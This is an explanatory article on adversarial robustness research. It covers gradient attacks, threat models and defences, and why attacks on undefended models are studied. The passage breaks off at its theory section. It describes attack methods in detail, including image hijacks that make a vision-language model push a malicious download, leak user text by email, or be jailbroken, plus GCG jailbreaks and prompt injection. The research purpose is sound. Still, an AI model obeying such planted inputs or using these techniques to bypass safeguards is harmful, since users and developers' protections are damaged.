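# Testing undefended models in adversarial robustness research, and why defences checked only against weak or black-box attacks fail

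## Attacks, defences and what the attacker knows

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or safe outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers in the field build attacks, which are methods for finding such inputs, and defences, which are changes to a model or the system around it meant to make those inputs harder to find or less harmful. The field developed around image classifiers after 2013 and has since spread to language models, where the attacker writes text instead of altering pictures.

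Researchers often try a new attack first on a model with no defence. When they propose a defence, they often report that it stops nearly every attack they tried, but it then fails once somebody studies it and designs an attack for it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. The value of these tests depends on what the attacker could do and what the attacker knew.

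### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, usually by so little that a person would not notice. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers added a faint pattern resembling coloured static to a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The altered picture still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

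Goodfellow and colleagues computed the static from the gradient of the model's error. The gradient is a list with one number for each colour value in the picture, giving how fast the error would grow if that value rose slightly. They kept only the sign of each number and moved every colour value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. They called this the fast gradient sign method. A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

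Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the total by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this sum to be vulnerable in the same way.

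An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. The most common rule caps the change to each colour value separately. A standard setting is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Other rules limit the number of altered pixels or the overall distance between the original and altered pictures. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly, but they argue that a model that fails under such a narrow rule will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

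### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a stronger procedure that takes many small ones, projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a randomly chosen point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's error at the current picture, and move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error.
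3. Pull any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where *x* is the original picture, *xᵗ* the altered picture after *t* rounds, *y* the correct label, θ the model's weights and *L* the loss, which is the measure of error. The set 𝒮 contains every change the budget allows, and Π is the projection back into it.

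On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their defended model against projected gradient descent with seven steps of 2 levels each and a total budget of 8 levels, then tested it with up to twenty steps. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than projected gradient descent, which became the usual starting point for testing image defences. The attack needs a useful gradient, however, and some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial inputs, a fault that researchers call gradient masking.

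### Counting successes

Researchers usually describe a defended classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary model with no defence has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top-ranked defended model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's organisers measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* (2020) describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks.

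Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. The second-ranked model on the same leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% after testers adapted the attack to an unusual component of the model.

A defence can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 184 defended classifiers with undefended models of the same or similar architecture and found that the defended models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the budget. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models almost always omit the undefended model's accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much the defence reduced it.

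Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. It can differ from 100% minus the robust accuracy. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly before an attack and 40 afterwards, its robust accuracy is 40%, but the attack succeeded on half of the 80 pictures it first labelled correctly. Papers differ on whether to count the other 20. The success rate also depends on the goal, because forcing a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) is harder than forcing any wrong label.

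### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Work on language models mostly reports attack success rates, and it concerns two kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who uses an input to get the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The harm usually falls on the public.

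A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in material the model will process for a user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. The user is the victim and may lose private data, or the model may delete files or send messages in the user's name.

Projected gradient descent does not carry over neatly to language models. A pixel's colour can be changed very slightly, but a word can only be replaced with another word, and one replacement may alter a model's behaviour a great deal or not at all. GCG, a well-known gradient-based method, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each, about 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text: automated search, reinforcement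 learning (in which a second language model learns from feedback to write better attacks), and trial and error by people.

### Threat models and grades of knowledge

A threat model states the goal, knowledge and permitted actions of the attacker that a defence is meant to withstand. In malware detection, for example, the only goal that matters may be getting a malicious program past the detector, and the permitted actions are any edits that leave the program working. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defence. If the designers promise protection only against changes up to a certain size, a larger change that gets through may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute their claim.

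Of the three parts, knowledge causes most of the trouble in what follows. Researchers commonly work with four grades of it.

The weakest attacker, called oblivious, makes adversarial inputs without regard to the defence, perhaps by reusing a fixed set of old ones. The tester then checks whether these inputs still fool the defended model. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum.

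A black-box attacker can query the model but cannot look inside it. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer. The attacker can start with a picture that already receives the wanted label and move it step by step towards the picture it should resemble, keeping only the steps that preserve the label. *Guessing Smart* (2018) gives an example from a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, which labelled an altered photograph of a person as a bear after 346 queries. The attack did not use the confidence scores that the service displayed. The alteration was small but still visible.

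A black-box attacker who sees the model's scores also learns how confident the model is in each answer, and can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of nearby inputs. This can work even when the scores are hard to interpret. Google Cloud Vision returns numbers that seem to be neither probabilities nor the raw outputs from which a network computes them, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) still produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers and that the service labelled "dog".

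A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack. The attacker builds adversarial inputs on a substitute model they have full access to, then uses them on the target. This often succeeds even when the two models have different architectures and training data.

At the top is the white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and gradients and knows how the defence works.

The labels vary between papers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who does not know that there is a defence. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, list the same term as a name for black-box attacks that make no queries.

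### Gradients and knowledge of the defence

The term "white-box" covers two advantages that an attacker can have separately: access to the model's gradients and knowledge of the defence. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) explicitly counts adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, as white-box. Its black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system.

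| | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows how the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sends in old adversarial inputs made on other models | Searches by repeated queries for inputs that get past this defence, or trains a substitute that has the same defence |
| Weights and gradients | Runs a standard attack with its usual settings | Rewrites the attack's objective so that an input must defeat the model and the defence together |

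A researcher who runs projected gradient descent with default settings on a new defence can truthfully report a white-box test, even if nobody has tried to find a way around that defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that running even the best existing attacks is insufficient, because the attacks' inventors tuned them on earlier models and defences.

The upper right cell also has a long history. Carlini and Wagner described a "limited-knowledge" attacker who knows which detection scheme the target uses and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute in the same way on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access to it, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the target.

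Figures from Mądry and colleagues suggest how much each kind of knowledge can help an attacker. Their defended CIFAR-10 classifier got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right. They attacked it with seven-step projected gradient descent. Pictures built on an undefended copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, so an attacker unaware of the defence would have achieved almost nothing. Pictures built on a separately trained copy with the same defence lowered it to 64.2%. Using the target's own gradients lowered it to 50.0%, or to 45.8% with twenty steps. Copying the defence, without access to the target's weights, therefore reduced accuracy by more than the target's gradients did when added afterwards. These results come from one network with one defence, and the attacker had the right architecture for the copy, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

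### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Security researchers have since mostly rejected the argument that real attackers will not know how a defence works, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle in full to machine learning, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret, even under a black-box threat model.

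The principle allows small secrets, as cryptography does with keys. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to extract it. Random numbers generated afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

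Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing power and give their attackers plenty of it. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is far less secure than a cipher, which would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver.

### Families of defence

Most defences belong to one of these families, and some combine several:

- Input processing: the defender transforms each input before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring a picture, in the hope of washing out the perturbation.
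- Detectors: a second network or a statistical test flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them.
- Randomisation: the system adds noise or makes other random choices each time it runs, so that an attacker cannot predict its exact behaviour.
- Adversarial training: the developer trains the model on adversarial inputs, recomputing them against the model as it learns.
- Certified defences: the designer supplies a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output.
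- Prompts and filters for language models: the developer adds instructions that restate the user's task or warn against planted text, or has another model screen what goes in and comes out.

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their work:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

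The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum represents the developer, who chooses weights θ that keep the average damage small. The trained model's robustness depends heavily on how well the developer solves the inner problem during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples and cut its error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples and allowed large changes, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against projected gradient descent.

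Developers of language models also train on attacks, but they often use examples they collected or generated beforehand and don't recompute them as the model changes. This is weaker than the procedure the formula describes, even when it has the same name.

### What "undefended" means

An undefended model has no component meant to resist the attack being tested. An image classifier, for example, is undefended if its developer trained it on ordinary pictures and added nothing to resist attacks. Because the definition depends on the attack, a chatbot whose filter blocks questions about weapons is still undefended against prompt injection if nothing in the system deals with planted instructions.

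A safety-trained chatbot is a borderline case. Developers train most public chatbots to refuse certain requests, and NIST treats technical measures against misuse as protections that attackers try to circumvent, which would make refusal training a defence. A model that never refuses will answer a harmful question without any attack, so a jailbreak presupposes some protection of this kind. But to measure what a new filter adds, a researcher has to compare the same safety-trained chatbot with and without the filter. Nasr and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they assess defences that consist of added prompts.

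By that usage, an "undefended" chatbot may still have been trained to refuse many requests, so a successful attack on it has overcome some resistance. An undefended image classifier offers no such resistance, so results on the two can be compared only if the researchers report how the chatbot was trained.

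## Why researchers attack models with no defence

Researchers attack undefended models for four reasons: to get a baseline for measuring what a defence adds, to check whether an attack works at all, to build adversarial inputs for use on the defended version, and to study undefended models in their own right. The last reason needs the most argument, because results on undefended models might seem irrelevant to defended ones.

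### Measuring what a defence adds

A success rate against a defended model means little until the reader knows how often the same attack succeeds without the defence. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested 20 jailbreak prompts on each of two open chatbots, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a self-reminder, an added prompt telling the chatbot to answer responsibly. Without the reminder, the attacks succeeded 50% of the time on Mistral and 45% on Llama. With it, they succeeded 10% and 5% of the time. The reminder lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points on both models, though the defended rates alone could suggest that it protected Llama better.

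A baseline can also suggest that a defence makes a model easier to attack. When the researchers had a model paraphrase each prompt before Mistral received it, 12 of the 20 attacks succeeded, against 10 with no defence, a difference they consider too small to support a strong claim. Nobody adapted the prompts to either defence, so the favourable figures are limited evidence too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says non-adaptive tests are valuable for measuring baseline vulnerability, but warns that they often leave out what a resourceful attacker would do next.

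Low baselines need careful interpretation too, because a model can fail to produce harmful text out of incompetence. *SoK* (2025), which compares many prompt attacks under one protocol, reports that the open model Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of harmful requests in their original form, but an average of only 24.8% after attacks rewrote them. This drop doesn't show that the model resisted the attacks, since the rewritten requests may have been too hard for it to follow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoids a similar confusion by counting only the inputs that a model handled correctly before the attack.

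Researchers also compare a new defence with older ones, and an error in that comparison can exaggerate the new defence's benefit just as much. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) identifies such an error in the evaluation of SABRE, a defence that processes images before a classifier receives them. SABRE's designers reported that adversarial training kept only 30% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The correct figure was around 90%, so SABRE's improvement looked far larger than it was.

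### Checking that the attack works

When an attack fails against a new defence, the defence may have stopped it, or something unrelated may have. Designers rarely add protective parts alone. They often make further changes to offset a side effect, such as lost accuracy, and any of these can upset an attack that its inventors tuned on ordinary networks. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends a control for such cases:

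1. Sort the designers' changes into those meant to resist attacks and those made for other reasons.
2. Remove the protective changes and keep the rest.
3. Attack this stripped model and check that the attack now succeeds.
4. If it still fails, look for the fault in the attack, because parts that nobody meant as protection are probably interfering with it.

Suppose a designer adds a blurring step and then, to recover the lost accuracy, changes how each neuron computes its output. The tester removes the blurring and keeps the changed neurons. If projected gradient descent fails against this model, the changed neurons are probably making the gradient unreliable, and the attack's earlier failure against the full defence was not evidence that blurring helps.

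A similar check applies to defences with an adjustable setting. If the designers believe that raising the setting makes attacks harder, they should also lower it and show that the model becomes vulnerable. If a defence makes random choices, the tester can fix them and confirm that the attack then works.

The guide pays special attention to components that are not differentiable, meaning that they have no useful gradient. Rounding is the simplest case. If a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the rounded picture exactly as it was. The computed gradient is then zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The guide's checklist advises putting such components into an otherwise undefended model and verifying that attacks succeed there. A tester whose attack fails this check can approximate the gradient with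 a method called BPDA. If the component *g* returns roughly what it receives, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, the tester runs *g* exactly when computing the model's output but treats it as though it changed nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Carlini and colleagues say they included each item on their checklist because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw. They also warn that a useless defence could pass every item. It could pass the control, for example, by masking the gradient. The attack would then fail against the defended model but succeed once the tester removed the defence, making the defence look effective. Passing the control therefore rules out one kind of faulty attack but not others.

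Removing parts of a defence can also show which part provides the protection. SABRE's designers had not done this. In one revised version, their code rounded each pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white. Carlini repaired the attack and reached a 21% success rate, higher than the 13% that an earlier paper had reported against rounding alone. When Carlini let pixels take eleven shades instead of two, the attack succeeded every time. All the protection had come from the rounding rather than from SABRE's own method.

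### Building attacks for the defended version

An undefended model is also convenient for preparing a transfer attack. The attacker can build the adversarial inputs on it instead of following the defended model's gradient, which may be useless. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a source model as similar to the target as possible. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a good candidate because gradient attacks on it reliably produce pictures that it misclassifies with high confidence, and such pictures are likely to transfer. If they fool the defended model after a direct attack has failed, the defence was probably masking the model's gradient.

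This test is good at exposing false robustness but poor at measuring real robustness. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, using both undefended and defended models as sources. They took the defended models from the RobustBench collection. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The defended source has the median robustness in the RobustBench collection.

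| Source of the attack | Undefended targets, CIFAR-10 | Defended targets, CIFAR-10 | Undefended targets, ImageNet | Defended targets, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended model | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks worked best when the source and target models were either both defended or both undefended. The best attack from an undefended source lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended source lowered it by 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. The robustness of the defended source made little difference. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended sources, badly underestimated how well transfer attacks work on defended models.

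The guide had already recommended an adversarially trained source model as a second choice, and the figures from Mądry and colleagues in the previous section support that advice. A designer who tests a defence only on adversarial images made with an undefended network has left out the harder test.

### An argument for taking undefended results seriously

The remaining use treats the undefended model as worth knowing about for itself. Researchers usually make the points behind it separately, but together they form an argument:

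1. Many models run without any defence against the attack in question.
2. A defence that nobody has seriously attacked carries little evidential weight.
3. When researchers did attack defences seriously, the defences often fell back towards the undefended level.
4. Therefore the undefended result is the default estimate of how a system would fare, until its defence survives a serious attack.

If many models run undefended, the results apply to them directly, whatever happens to defences. If the two claims about defences are right, the results also apply to systems that have some protection. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

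An attack on an undefended model doesn't break a defence, because such a model comes with no claim to refute. Some designers also claim only narrow protection. *PubDef* (2023) describes a defence built specifically against transfer attacks from public models. Its designers report that projected gradient descent with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%, and they rely on other safeguards against white-box attackers. That figure doesn't refute their claim, though it matters a great deal to anyone thinking of publishing the weights.

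### Image hijacks

In *Image Hijacks*, for example, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Its language component, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but the system had no defence against altered pictures.

An image hijack is a picture altered so that the model behaves as the attacker wants, whatever the user happens to ask. Bailey and colleagues imagined an assistant that reads web pages and can send email for its user. A hostile picture on one of those pages could then work as a prompt injection. They made the pictures with projected gradient descent, which they used to solve

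$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{q \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x,q),\,B(q)\big)$$

Here *q* is a user's text, *C* is a large collection of these texts, *M*(*x*, *q*) is the model's prediction of its reply to *q* and picture *x*, and *B*(*q*) is the reply the attacker wants. The loss ℒ measures how far *M*(*x*, *q*) is from *B*(*q*). Because the sum covers thousands of different texts, the resulting picture also works with texts the attacker never tried.

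The fixed-string attack aimed to make the model always reply with the same sentence, which sent the user to a malicious download. The researchers tested it on 1,000 new requests and counted a success only if the reply matched the sentence exactly. In the leak attack, the model had to copy the user's text into a correctly formatted command to email it to the attacker. The researchers also tried a jailbreak and judged its 100 test cases by hand.

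| Allowed change to each colour value | Fixed string | Leaked text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified picture) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 64% |

The baseline is the success rate with the unmodified picture. LLaVA never produced the malicious sentence in that case, so the whole 99% is due to the attack. For the jailbreak the baseline is 4%, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that training the language model to handle pictures had removed some of its refusals. With perturbations limited to 2/255, the jailbreak succeeded 8% of the time, only four percentage points above the baseline.

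A white-box attack on an undefended model does not always succeed. The fixed-string attack never worked at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and worked 94% of the time at 4/255. The researchers found no working image at 2/255 with up to twelve hours of computing on one graphics processor, but one may still exist.

The table has another sign that the attack missed some successes. An attacker with no limit can use any picture that an attacker limited to 8/255 can, so the best possible success rate cannot be lower without the limit. Yet the jailbreak rate fell from 92% to 64% when the limit was removed. Bailey and colleagues think the pictures had become too closely fitted to the opening words of the replies in the training examples, which made them worse at getting the model to answer the request. The high figures are therefore best read as minimums.

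In some settings the attacker controls only part of a picture. When the researchers could alter only a 60-by-60-pixel square in a fixed place, about 7% of the image, the fixed-string attack worked 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image for the attack to reach 98%. They also tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, which was much harder. Their pictures succeeded on 5% of test questions with changes limited to 8/255, and on 85% with no limit.

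Bailey and colleagues also attacked the same model with GCG, a gradient-based text attack. GCG's success rate was 82% on the jailbreak, 13.5% on the fixed string and 0% on the leak. A tester who had tried only text attacks would have concluded that LLaVA was easy to jailbreak but fairly hard to control in other ways.

### What a transfer-only test would have missed

Bailey and colleagues next tested whether their fixed-string pictures transferred between models. Pictures made on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another vision-language model, and pictures made on BLIP-2 had a 0% success rate on LLaVA. A tester who lacked LLaVA's weights and used pictures made on BLIP-2 would have reported that LLaVA resisted every attack, but pictures made with LLaVA's weights succeeded 99% of the time. LLaVA had no defence in either case, so a model can score perfectly against transferred pictures without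 any protection.

A picture built on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, worked on them 99.8% and 80.6% of the time respectively, but still never worked on BLIP-2. It did bring BLIP-2 closer to producing the sentence, which the success rate doesn't show. The loss on that model fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found the same pattern in more than 40 open models. Their jailbreak images always worked on the models they were made to attack and hardly ever on others. Images made to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but on no other models.

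Attacks transferred better only between closely related models. When two models started from identical components but differed in some of their training data, the share of harmful and useful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight close relatives of a target at once, they came near the maximum for most targets. An application built on a lightly modified open model could therefore be vulnerable even if its owner keeps the modified weights private.

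Later work has found more transfer, mostly for the easier goal of changing what a picture appears to contain. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which altered pictures made commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe the wrong thing, such as a dog where the original showed a panda. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether small commercial models could still tell if a picture and a text matched. An established transfer attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. Bailey and colleagues had tried to hide instructions in a picture, and they noted that methods for changing what a picture appears to contain don't simply extend to that goal.

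*PHANTOM* (2026) comes closer to that harder goal, with jailbreaks that combine text and pictures. Their average success rates against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ranged from about 16% to 49%, and the newer model did worse in both sets of tests. The near-total failure of transfer in 2024 was therefore specific to particular attacks and goals, and it was never safe to assume that it applied to vision-language models in general.

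### Noise, compression and the choice of open models

Bailey and colleagues also gave LLaVA two simple defences, one that added random noise to each picture before the model received it and one that compressed the picture as a JPEG. Attack pictures with a movable square still worked after heavy noise or compression. Some of these squares had developed recognisable text and objects, which noise doesn't easily erase. Among the pictures that limited how much each colour value could change, those with a larger limit withstood noise better.

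These tests were oblivious, meaning that the researchers made the pictures before adding the defences and, as they acknowledge, did not remake them afterwards. A picture that still works in such a test is evidence against the defence, because an attacker who prepared for the noise could presumably do at least as well, but a picture that stops working is much weaker evidence for the defence. For example, a defender might reasonably hope to compress every picture so heavily that small perturbations vanish, since a chatbot often needs little detail to answer a question. Testing that idea would require pictures made by an attack that takes the compression into account.

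Bailey and colleagues give two reasons for working on open models. A weakness in an open model suggests that closed models may have similar weaknesses, even if finding them requires different methods. Many products also use open models, so attacks on those models matter directly. Two models can share a kind of weakness even if each needs its own attack image, as LLaVA and BLIP-2 apparently did, so the failed transfer to BLIP-2 doesn't contradict the first reason.

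Open models are also better for experiments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that companies update closed models without notice and add filters and other processing that outsiders cannot inspect. A researcher who attacks such a product often can't tell which version responded or which component stopped the attack, and can't switch off the defences to get a baseline.

### How many models run undefended?

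The evidence for the popular claim that many models lack defences is fairly limited. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey of organisations in which most knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study or counter them. One remark from the survey was that the subject "looks futuristic". The survey predates the spread of chatbots and is weak evidence of practice in 2026.

The leading commercial products now have safeguards, often in several layers. Howe and colleagues studied language models without safety training, and concede that this is "not a realistic setting" because developers usually give public models such training before release. The research group FAR.AI states on its page *AI Security & Red-Teaming* that developers deploy frontier systems in high-stakes settings faster than anyone tests their defences. FAR.AI does such testing itself, so it has an interest in saying this, and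 its complaint is more about untested defences than missing ones.

The claim that a model has no defence is easier to support when it names an attack, since a model with extensive safety training may, like LLaVA, have no defence against altered pictures. Anyone can download an open model and build a product on it without adding a filter. We don't know how many people do this, but results on undefended models are directly useful as long as the number is not small.

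### How far past failures predict new ones

A defence that nobody has attacked carries little weight because attacking one properly is hard. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail because they were applied with a correctable error, and that designers who have spent months on a defence are badly placed to notice. Few other researchers check, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Certified defences are an exception, since a correct proof is evidence of robustness before anyone attacks the model, though only for the inputs and changes it covers.

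Defences that did face serious attacks have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences. Rando and colleagues cite language-model defences whose original tests also overestimated their robustness.

One way to see how much the record supports is to write the estimate as a formula. Let *u* be the attack's success rate on the undefended model, *c* the rate the designers report with their defence in place, and *p* the probability that their figure would survive a serious attack. If a failed defence falls all the way back to *u*, the expected success rate is

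$$s = p\,c + (1-p)\,u$$

An attack might succeed 99% of the time without a defence and, according to the defence's designers, 5% of the time with it. If one such defence in five survives, the attack's expected success rate against the defended model is about 80%. If four in five survive, it is about 24%. Using the undefended result as the default assumes that *p*, the share of such defences that survive, is small.

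That assumption seems reasonable for a new and unfamiliar method, but it is wrong for adversarial training, which has kept much of its robustness through years of attacks, as the RobustBench scores in the previous section suggest. Assuming 0% robust accuracy for every new adversarially trained classifier would be wrong nearly every time. Re-examined defences may also be unrepresentative if researchers prefer targets that already look weak. Defences often fail only partially, so an attacker may achieve less than *u* even against a broken one.

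Even this successful family of defences has improved slowly. Bailey and colleagues note that the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. They warn that image hijacks could stay unsolved for years if they prove equally hard to defend against.

Adversarial training can also fail in other settings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing system. The programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although amateur players could beat them. The core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

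### Whether larger models resist better

If size alone made language models hard to attack, researchers could learn little about the larger models of 2026 from results on a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. The KataGo result suggests that great ability isn't enough to make a model robust. Howe and colleagues tested whether larger language models are harder to attack, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the models to classify text, with no safety training, and attacked each one with GCG.

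Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that required comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for a second family of models, Qwen2.5, were similarly mixed. Using more computation for the attack, by contrast, raised its success rate smoothly across models and tasks.

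Several later studies also found that size is an unreliable guide to robustness. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.11 between size and average attack success among small chatbots. For two attacks in ordinary, meaningful language, the larger models were more vulnerable, perhaps because they understood the attacks better. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, larger models tended to resist better, but the trend across seven models was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that scores text quality, none with any known adversarial training, and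 found that the middle size was generally the most robust.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports the opposite conclusion, but for a different attack. The attacker gives a model worked examples, some with wrong labels, and the researchers measure what share of wrong labels the model tolerates. With eight examples, tolerance rose from 44% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 51% in one with 1.5 billion. With four examples, however, a model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more than one with 7 billion. Larger models may well be better at ignoring bad examples without being better at resisting text that an attacker has optimised against them.

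Model size matters more once developers train against attacks. When Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker moved the adversarial text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through. The training did not reliably help models of any size when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

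## Theory: what a failed attack can and cannot show

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, because anyone can give it the altered picture and see the wrong answer. After a failed attack, the researcher can't know from the failure alone whether no such picture exists within the budget or the attack missed it. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

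### Adversarial risk

The formula for adversarial training in the first section already contains such a definition. Once the developer has finished choosing the weights θ, what remains is

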